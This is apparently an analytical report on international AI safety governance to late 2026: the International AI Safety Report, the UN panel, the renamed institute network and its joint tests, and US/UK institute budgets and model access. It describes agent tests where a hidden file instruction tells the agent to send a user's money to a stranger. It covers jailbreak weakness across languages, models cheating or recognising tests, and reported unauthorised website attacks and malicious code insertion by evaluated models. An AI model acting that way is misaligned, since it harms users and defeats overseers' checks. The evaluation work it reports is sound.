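Panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and some governments have done so. In Britain the technology secretary sent the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, which questions ministers about AI. In the covering letter, which Parliament published, the technology department (DSIT) called the Report a landmark for international collaboration and promised to place a copy in the parliamentary libraries. Because DSIT also runs the Report's secretariat, the letter is poor evidence that the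 Report has influence beyond its sponsor.

Australia is a better case. Its seat on the panel was vacant in July 2025, but the government later filled it with Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO. The industry department then published its own summary for Australian readers, *International AI safety report 2026*, which also names the four Australian organisations that contributed. It updated the summary in June 2026. The government had no part in running the Report but still thought it worth presenting as official information. The department drew no policy from the Report in that summary.

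Ministers' endorsements of the Report tend to be general. Vaishnaw came closest to discussing policy in his foreword, which mentioned model tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. One aim of the Report was to inform the summit that his government hosted two weeks later, but it had no visible influence on the New Delhi declaration.

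The Report has also reached readers through universities and law firms. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a presentation at Daystar University in Kenya, one of the 29 countries on the panel. Covington's lawyers recommended the Report to companies' in-house counsel and expected it to serve as a reference for forthcoming regulation. This shows that the Report circulated, but not that decision-makers used it, because neither the British letter nor the Australian summary records a decision that relied on it. Scientific assessments often influence officials without leaving a trace, so the Report may have had more effect than these documents show, but supporters of the open-channel claim cannot count undocumented influence as evidence.

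### A rival or a partner at the UN?

The day after the 2026 edition came out, the UN announced the names of 40 experts for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly then appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. Two members are from the United States and two from China. Others come from countries with no seat on the Report's panel, such as Russia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa. The members are independent experts, so the two Americans do not make up for the US government's absence from the Report's panel.

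The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the task of reporting every year on the capabilities, risks and impacts of AI, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the panel's website, the report covers seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, security, and the management of AI systems.

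That range is much wider than the Report's, but the two overlap on the most serious questions. The UN panel chiefly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a problem almost identical to the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time it is clear. In the panel's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the Report, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

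Some experts had wanted two bodies from the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed a broad assessment at the UN, where every country would have a voice, and a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. It warned that if one organisation produced both, the narrower report could lose speed and focus, and that a purely technical process under the UN could dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy of universal membership. The 2026 arrangement looks much like this proposal, and Bengio narrowed the Report partly to fit this arrangement. But Carnegie's plan also gave the separate report a permanent institutional home and broader international participation. The Report still has neither, and it has one country fewer than in 2025.

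For now the Report and the UN panel complement each other. The Report goes deeper into fewer risks, and its chair can settle the text without asking governments. But the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, members with fixed terms and a place in the diplomatic calendar, all of which the Report lacks. The panel also plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, which do the same job as the Report's Key Updates did in late 2025. It published the first on 21 September 2026, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). If the British government wanted to save money, it could reasonably ask why it should keep paying for the Report's secretariat when the same scientist heads the UN panel. It had already said it would look for a long-term home for the Report in the UN's talks, among other places.

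If the Report moved to the UN, it would not necessarily be a defeat for the summits, since the Bletchley governments created the Report and the UN would inherit its methods and some of its people. But a panel that answers to 193 countries and has seven subjects to cover might give severe risk less room than a Report devoted to it. This is less likely while Bengio is involved in both, though that puts a heavy load on him. The UN panel will publish its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The team behind the Report has published before every summit since Bletchley Park, and if it does so again, a third edition will be due before governments meet in Geneva in June.

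## Did the network of safety institutes keep working together?

The Network faced a harder problem than the Report in 2025, because the American government had helped to found it and held the chair. The nine other members could hardly have carried on as before without the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. But the United States stayed, and the Network still has its original ten members. It has met every few months and published its first joint guidance in July 2026. However, it has dropped the word "safety" from its name and narrowed its purpose.

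### From safety to measurement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) said that the members' institutes aimed to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The word "risks" appears seven times in about 500 words.

A fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, describes other plans the members made at the launch. They agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as being transparent and reproducible, and planned a roadmap toward a common approach. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning text, images and other media made with AI. USAID, the American aid agency, was to provide $3.8 million of this, but the Trump administration closed it in 2025, so some of the money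 may never have arrived.

The members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The British government announced it in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which does not mention risk and uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name. Its main themes are measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the Network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The comparison is a little unfair to the Network, because one government's press release is not a new mission statement, but the Network's 2026 publications have the same emphasis.

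| Aim in November 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Narrowed to the science of measuring and testing AI |
| Common testing practices, possibly through joint tests | Kept, and now the main work, though as written guidance more than joint tests |
| Shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results | Partly kept: the first guidance covers how to run tests but not how to interpret them |
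| Bringing in countries at all levels of development | Absent from the 2025 announcement, but members still want tests to cover different languages and cultures |

The Network had the same members in July 2026 as at its launch. The lack of new members is a poor result for the fourth aim in the table, since the members had promised to engage countries in all regions of the world. India hosted the New Delhi summit but did not join the Network. China, which did not sign the Seoul texts from which the Network grew, is not a member either.

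### Three joint tests

The Network's main work in its first year was a series of three joint tests. The members wanted to learn whether different institutes could test a model the same way and get the same answer, and they treated the models' scores as secondary.

| | Pilot test | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results presented | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
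| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cyberattacks) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Languages | 14 in one of three parts | 10 | 9 in the fraud and data part |
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Crime, privacy, intellectual property, attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, data leaks, hacking puzzles |
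| United States a named participant | Yes | No | No |

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model on the same public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and had extracted the final answers differently. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent.

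The gap in the reading test was deliberate. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. If a law had set a limit of 80 on a test like this, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test and stayed below it in the other two. Governments that want to agree limits based on test results would first have to solve this problem, so the Network's work on testing methods is more useful than it looks.

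Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next testing exercise (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The network's members presented it in Paris on the last day of the summit and the day after (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. The institutes translated almost 700 English prompts into nine other languages, though not all of them into every language, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's.

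Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. They were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. However, both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

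Vij and colleagues also checked whether another AI model could replace the human reviewers. It disagreed with them on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI judge rated the answer safe because of the warning. Human review was complicated too, because Canadian staff translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law, under which some prompts no longer tested misuse as intended. The results come from a single run in each language, with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

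The Network moved on to testing AI agents in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 156 tasks in each language, which the agents worked on with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent, both far below the scores in the language test.

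These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because a low pass rate partly reflects incompetence. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly, and the rate of such failures was about 30 percent in English. The AI judges were also less reliable than before, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

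The cyber part of the exercise came closest to the severe risks that governments had named at Bletchley Park. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, which anyone can download, on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks. They changed one setting at a time to see how much it mattered. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. A bigger budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, hardly helped. Chance mattered more than the token budget, since on the easier benchmark each model solved about half of the 79 puzzles in only some of its ten attempts. Five attempts per puzzle gave almost as certain a result as ten.

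The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) called the exercise an important step in the science of testing agents. The exercise was only a small step toward understanding severe risk, because none of the three tests covered biological weapons or loss of human control, and none of the reports describes a test of an unreleased model.

The United States is not among the nine participants Seah and colleagues name, although the Japan AI Safety Institute counts ten countries. The cyber testers used the US institute's version of one benchmark, so American work contributed to the testing even if American staff did not take part.

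Neither the San Diego nor the Seoul announcement mentions a fourth joint test. Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published a test it ran with its Korean counterpart. The test examined how agents expose sensitive data in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, a problem that the July 2025 exercise had revealed.

### San Diego, New Delhi and Seoul

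The Americans returned as hosts for the San Diego meeting, which took place alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, with companies and researchers present. The British institute became the Network's coordinator for 2026, responsible for turning the discussions into written guidance.

The first result was the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, which lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions. Some of the agreed points have little substance, such as "evaluations should be done for a reason". More substantively, the members agreed that testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, read transcripts of what the model did, state how uncertain their results are, and report each test separately so that readers do not confuse them.

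The open questions show that the members were still far apart. They had not settled how much testers should publish, since details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. They also had not agreed whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Fifteen months earlier, the Network had made a shared approach to risk assessment one of its priorities.

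The members planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit that month to compare lessons and agree on priorities. The UK institute's next account of the Network's work, in July, mentions no results from New Delhi.

The Seoul meeting in July 2026, held around another research conference, was more productive. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members completed their first best-practice document and published separate papers on questions left open in February. The French institute advised testers with little money to start with the decision a test is meant to inform, and to run quick tests before expensive ones. Singapore's paper covered testing whole products, not only the models inside them. Canada's paper advised testers to explain their methods fully but withhold details that could help someone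 build a weapon or bypass safeguards. The version published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also lists a contribution from the EU's AI Office. The Network's next guidance will cover agents.

### What the guidance asks of testers

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI models for governments and businesses. The document covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. Much of it builds on NIST's guidance.

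Testers should decide why they are testing before they choose a test. They should then define exactly which ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and check that the benchmark measures it. A benchmark is of little use for comparing the strongest models if they all get nearly full marks. It can also mislead if its questions were in a model's training data, because the model may have learned the answers.

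Testers should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria, but they need not always prompt the models in the same way. To see how well one particular prompt works, they should keep the wording and settings fixed. To measure the most that each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each. In the pilot, the American reading score came closer to measuring the model's best performance, while the British score measured what it did with simple instructions, so by this rule neither was wrong.

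Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show under its default settings. Testers do this by trying different prompts and settings, and they risk tuning the model to the particular questions in the test. The members therefore tell testers to divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful to explore with, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent held back for the final score. The members call reusing the tuning questions for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

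For a benchmark of 200 questions, this could mean 5 for exploring, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final score. If a model got half of those 45 right, its score would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, too wide to separate two similar models. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and say the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

Besides the average score, testers should keep everything the model received and produced, along with the AI judge's assessments. They should record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code, all the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also label each run as a trial or a final test. In the pilot, the three institutes could trace why their maths scores differed only because they had kept such records.

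The members acknowledge that good procedure cannot solve some problems. A model may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, so testers should cut off internet access where they can and read the transcripts. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testers should report any sign of this, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet know how to measure that.

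The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or "uplift" studies, which measure whether AI helps people do something better than they could with, say, an internet search. These omissions matter because fears about biological weapons are largely about uplift, and fears about loss of control are largely about how a model tends to behave. The members may cover these subjects later. They say that many of their practices also apply to agents and refer readers to other work on the rest. Still, their first guidance is most useful for the kind of testing least relevant to severe risk.

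Australia contributed to the guidance and published it on its government website on 24 July (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026).

### Why did the name change?

One reading is that the members were retreating from safety, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) suggests. Other changes support this reading. Risk assessment went from a shared priority to an open question, synthetic content disappeared from the Network's published plans, and the guidance is about helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. One of the members' examples is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants.

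The other reading is that the members changed the name to keep the United States in. None of them has said so publicly, so the evidence is circumstantial. The American government had already removed "safety" from its institute's name, and the Network's old name would have been awkward for officials whose vice president had mocked the word in Paris. The United States was not a named participant in the two 2025 tests, but it hosted the meeting where the members confirmed the new name.

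NIST then presented the Network in terms that suited the administration and that it probably would not have used for a network of safety institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US institute founded the Network and took part in order to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

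In 2026 the US agency NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers and shifted its focus to measurement, adoption and innovation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. One of the consortium's six groups still works on chemical and biological security.

The Network probably dropped "safety" from its name to keep the Americans, rather than because of a general loss of interest in safety. Its members went on meeting and wrote more detailed guidance than before. The joint tests had also been about method from the start, and the pilot used school maths problems while the Network still had "safety" in its name. Britain had its own reason to be comfortable with the change, since its institute had already replaced "safety" with "security".

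But keeping the United States in the network meant that its members had to agree on less. The old Network's members had a shared statement that advanced AI poses risks and that their institutes existed partly to reduce them, while the new one's members need to agree only on measurement methods. This is a mixed result for a government that wants to limit AI one day. The United States still takes part, which it does not do for the Report, but the members no longer have to agree that advanced AI poses risks.

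### What the Network cannot do

The Network's mission statement describes it as a "forum", and it has never become more than that. It has set no thresholds for severe risk. Ministers at Seoul had planned to work on these, but the Network's founders did not include them among their four aims. The guidance of July 2026 explains how to get reliable test results but gives no rule for acting on them, such as a score at which anyone should stop.

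The Network also cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or punish a company that ignores its advice. Any access comes through individual institutes' own arrangements with companies. The guidance does not bind even the ten members, who wrote it as a list of things evaluators "should" do.

The Network's best chance of influence is through rules that others set. Its members note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires tests to be valid and reproducible, and their guidance could help companies and testers meet that requirement.

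A more basic problem is that China is not in the network. The institutes can test any Chinese model they can download, but Chinese officials have no say in how they do it. A limit on AI that China accepted would need measurements that China also trusted. Finlay's proposed link to the UN's scientific panel may be the easiest way to start involving China, since the panel has two Chinese members.

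## Did the national institutes keep their staff, money and access to models?

The Network depends on what its members contribute, and the UK and US institutes test frontier AI more than the others do. The UK institute kept working on the same subject after it changed its name and has far more money, but most of the models it needs belong to American companies, and in September 2026 it lacked access to at least one of them. The US institute is in the same country as those companies, but in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its evaluations.

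### The US institute: three names and a small budget

The Biden administration set up the US institute after the Bletchley Park summit to work out how businesses could test AI systems before launch. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The institute had worked with companies only by voluntary agreement, so it is unclear whether its standards had limited anyone.

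CAISI's mission changed less than Lutnick's words suggest. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test AI for national security risks. Its new tasks were to assess "adversary" systems, the risks of adopting foreign AI and the state of international competition. According to Capacity Media, Wired had reported earlier that year that managers were telling staff to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they tested.

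At the end of September 2026 Trump ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) recorded. NIST's main page on AI, which dates from 2017, became *Super intelligence*, and CAISI was so renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

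Its work with companies had meanwhile grown. In May 2026 the institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes them as building on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the new administration's policy. The agreements let government testers examine models before and after release, and on classified systems if necessary. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models.

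Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the US center's work in the 2026 fiscal year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, put that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI, whose models the US center would be testing, has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

The institute also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, was in charge when the May agreements were signed but resigned after three months, according to *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* in Transformer. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

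### Silence, and a new line to the White House

In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The reason is still not public. The institute might have good reason to withhold reports that describe dangerous capabilities, but it had published such reports before. Without the reports, others cannot repeat its work, which the Network's members had agreed in February should be possible.

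The institute's consortium of companies and researchers was no more open. It had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or results, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out in May.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who said they spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Its statement was about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

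Critics of the arrangement feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, but the worry about independence matters more for other governments. They would have to rely on American results if they ever agreed on limits with the United States, and they cannot check unpublished results.

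The institute is still publishing some work. On 24 November it asked for public comments by 22 February on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift matters for severe risk, and it is one of the subjects that the Network left out of its July guidance. But the draft gives advice on how to run tests and does not replace the missing reports on particular models.

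Scale AI signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025. The first result was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models answered most questions even when they had recognised them as possibly dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low. Scale published the results but kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

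### A bill to put the institute in law

The US institute exists by executive decision, so the executive branch could also abolish it. To address this risk, the House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the institute in law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

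The committee agreed more easily on the institute than on its budget. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the current sum but only about a quarter of what Britain spends. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

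The unanimous committee vote is among the better evidence that American support for the institute does not depend on one party. Republicans voted to make permanent a body that began under Biden, while the administration could not keep a director there. The bill is still far from becoming law.

### The UK institute: a new name for the same work

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name would match what most people expected of such a body, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name reflected a focus on serious risks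 from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to UK Parliament, he said the team had "always focussed on" these priorities.

The timing and the disclaimer about free speech suggest that Kyle had an American audience in mind as well as a British one. Even so, his account of the work has held up, since the institute's later research has been on the risks he listed, and on loss of control too. On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

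The institute also kept its funding. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, gives a government grant of £240 million in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, so the grant presumably covers several years. In May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By September it had more than 100 technical staff alone, according to the Mint column. Many had taken a pay cut to join.

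| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Present name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since autumn 2026 | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 |
| Annual budget | Up to $10 million | About £66 million |
| Director at the end of November 2026 | The head of NIST, acting | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 |
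| Reports on particular models | Stopped by August 2026 | Continued in 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The main disruption in Britain came from a change of prime minister. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham took office and abolished the technology department, DSIT, which had housed the institute. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. Four months later the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. Any loss of staff is not yet visible in the institute's output.

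Adam Beaumont, who had been in charge of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director of the AI Security Institute in October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. On 23 September the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

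The institute has no legal power. In July 2025 an opposition member asked whether ministers would give it some. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, by the existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

### What the UK institute tested in 2026

The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, found that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were helping non-experts do laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

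The institute became well known abroad through its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model, which it found substantially better at cyber offence than earlier systems. Within days, ministers cited the result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

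In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August the institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to *ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

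The Star reported that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It shares them with the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. This gives companies a practical reason to cooperate, which probably explains why a body without powers got so much access.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much access that is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have since named Mythos, Fable and Astra when it suited them, so the known tests lean toward successes. Parliament has also had difficulty getting answers in person. In September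 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, and wrote that this was not how public institutions should treat Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### The dispute over pre-release access

The UK institute's access to models came into question in early September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from it. The leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the week before, but it did not address Mythos 5.1.

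In a letter to Byrne's committee that month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", a passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. Anthropic's announcement had said the model was available only to certain American organisations, and the company said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, according to the Greek site Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*.

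By 25 September Politico had reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. It cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure first, because the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

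If that had always been the policy, it is unclear why the UK institute was able to test Mythos, Fable and Astra before release. American testers may have gone first each time, and Britain may not have had to wait long. Or the official may have been presenting a new restriction as an old one. The US government had already blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so a restriction on foreign testers would have been consistent with that.

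An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. On the record, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but de Zoete's letter identifies only Mythos 5.1.

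British ministers then lobbied, and Narayan later described weeks of work with the US government and the companies. This included a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. In a story carried by CNA, Reuters said spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, also citing the Telegraph.

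Narayan spoke the next day at Imperial College London. He said the government had worked "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon". That model is made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He did not say that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, as Reuters noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). The word "retain" let Narayan announce a success without admitting that there had been a problem.

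| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute | On the record: de Zoete's letter, and Anthropic's statement that only American organisations had it |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Unnamed: two sources in Politico, a British official in Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | An inference in the press, which Anthropic has not confirmed |
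| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph's report; Narayan's speech is consistent with it, but no American official confirmed it by name |
| The UK institute is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | On the record: Narayan |
| The UK institute has tested Mythos 5.1 | Nobody |

Reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", although he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's account, called the reversal a win for Burnham, which it was, but Narayan's remark is more important. Britain had kept its money, its staff and its good relations with the companies, and none of these would have protected its access if the White House had held to its request. An informal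 request was apparently enough to cut off that access and lobbying was enough to restore it, with no law involved on either side.

The dispute also showed that if foreign testers must wait for an American review, a slow review would delay the British institute's work. It is unclear which American office would have done the testing. If the job had fallen to the US institute, Britain would have been waiting on a body with no permanent director and a fraction of the British institute's budget.

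### Two other members: Singapore and the EU

Singapore's institute had less to lose from the dispute. It helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests, and the models named in the first two were already public, so it could do that work without any company's permission. A small institute can contribute a good deal to the science of testing this way, but it cannot warn anyone about a model before release. Such early warning made the British results on Mythos valuable to other governments.

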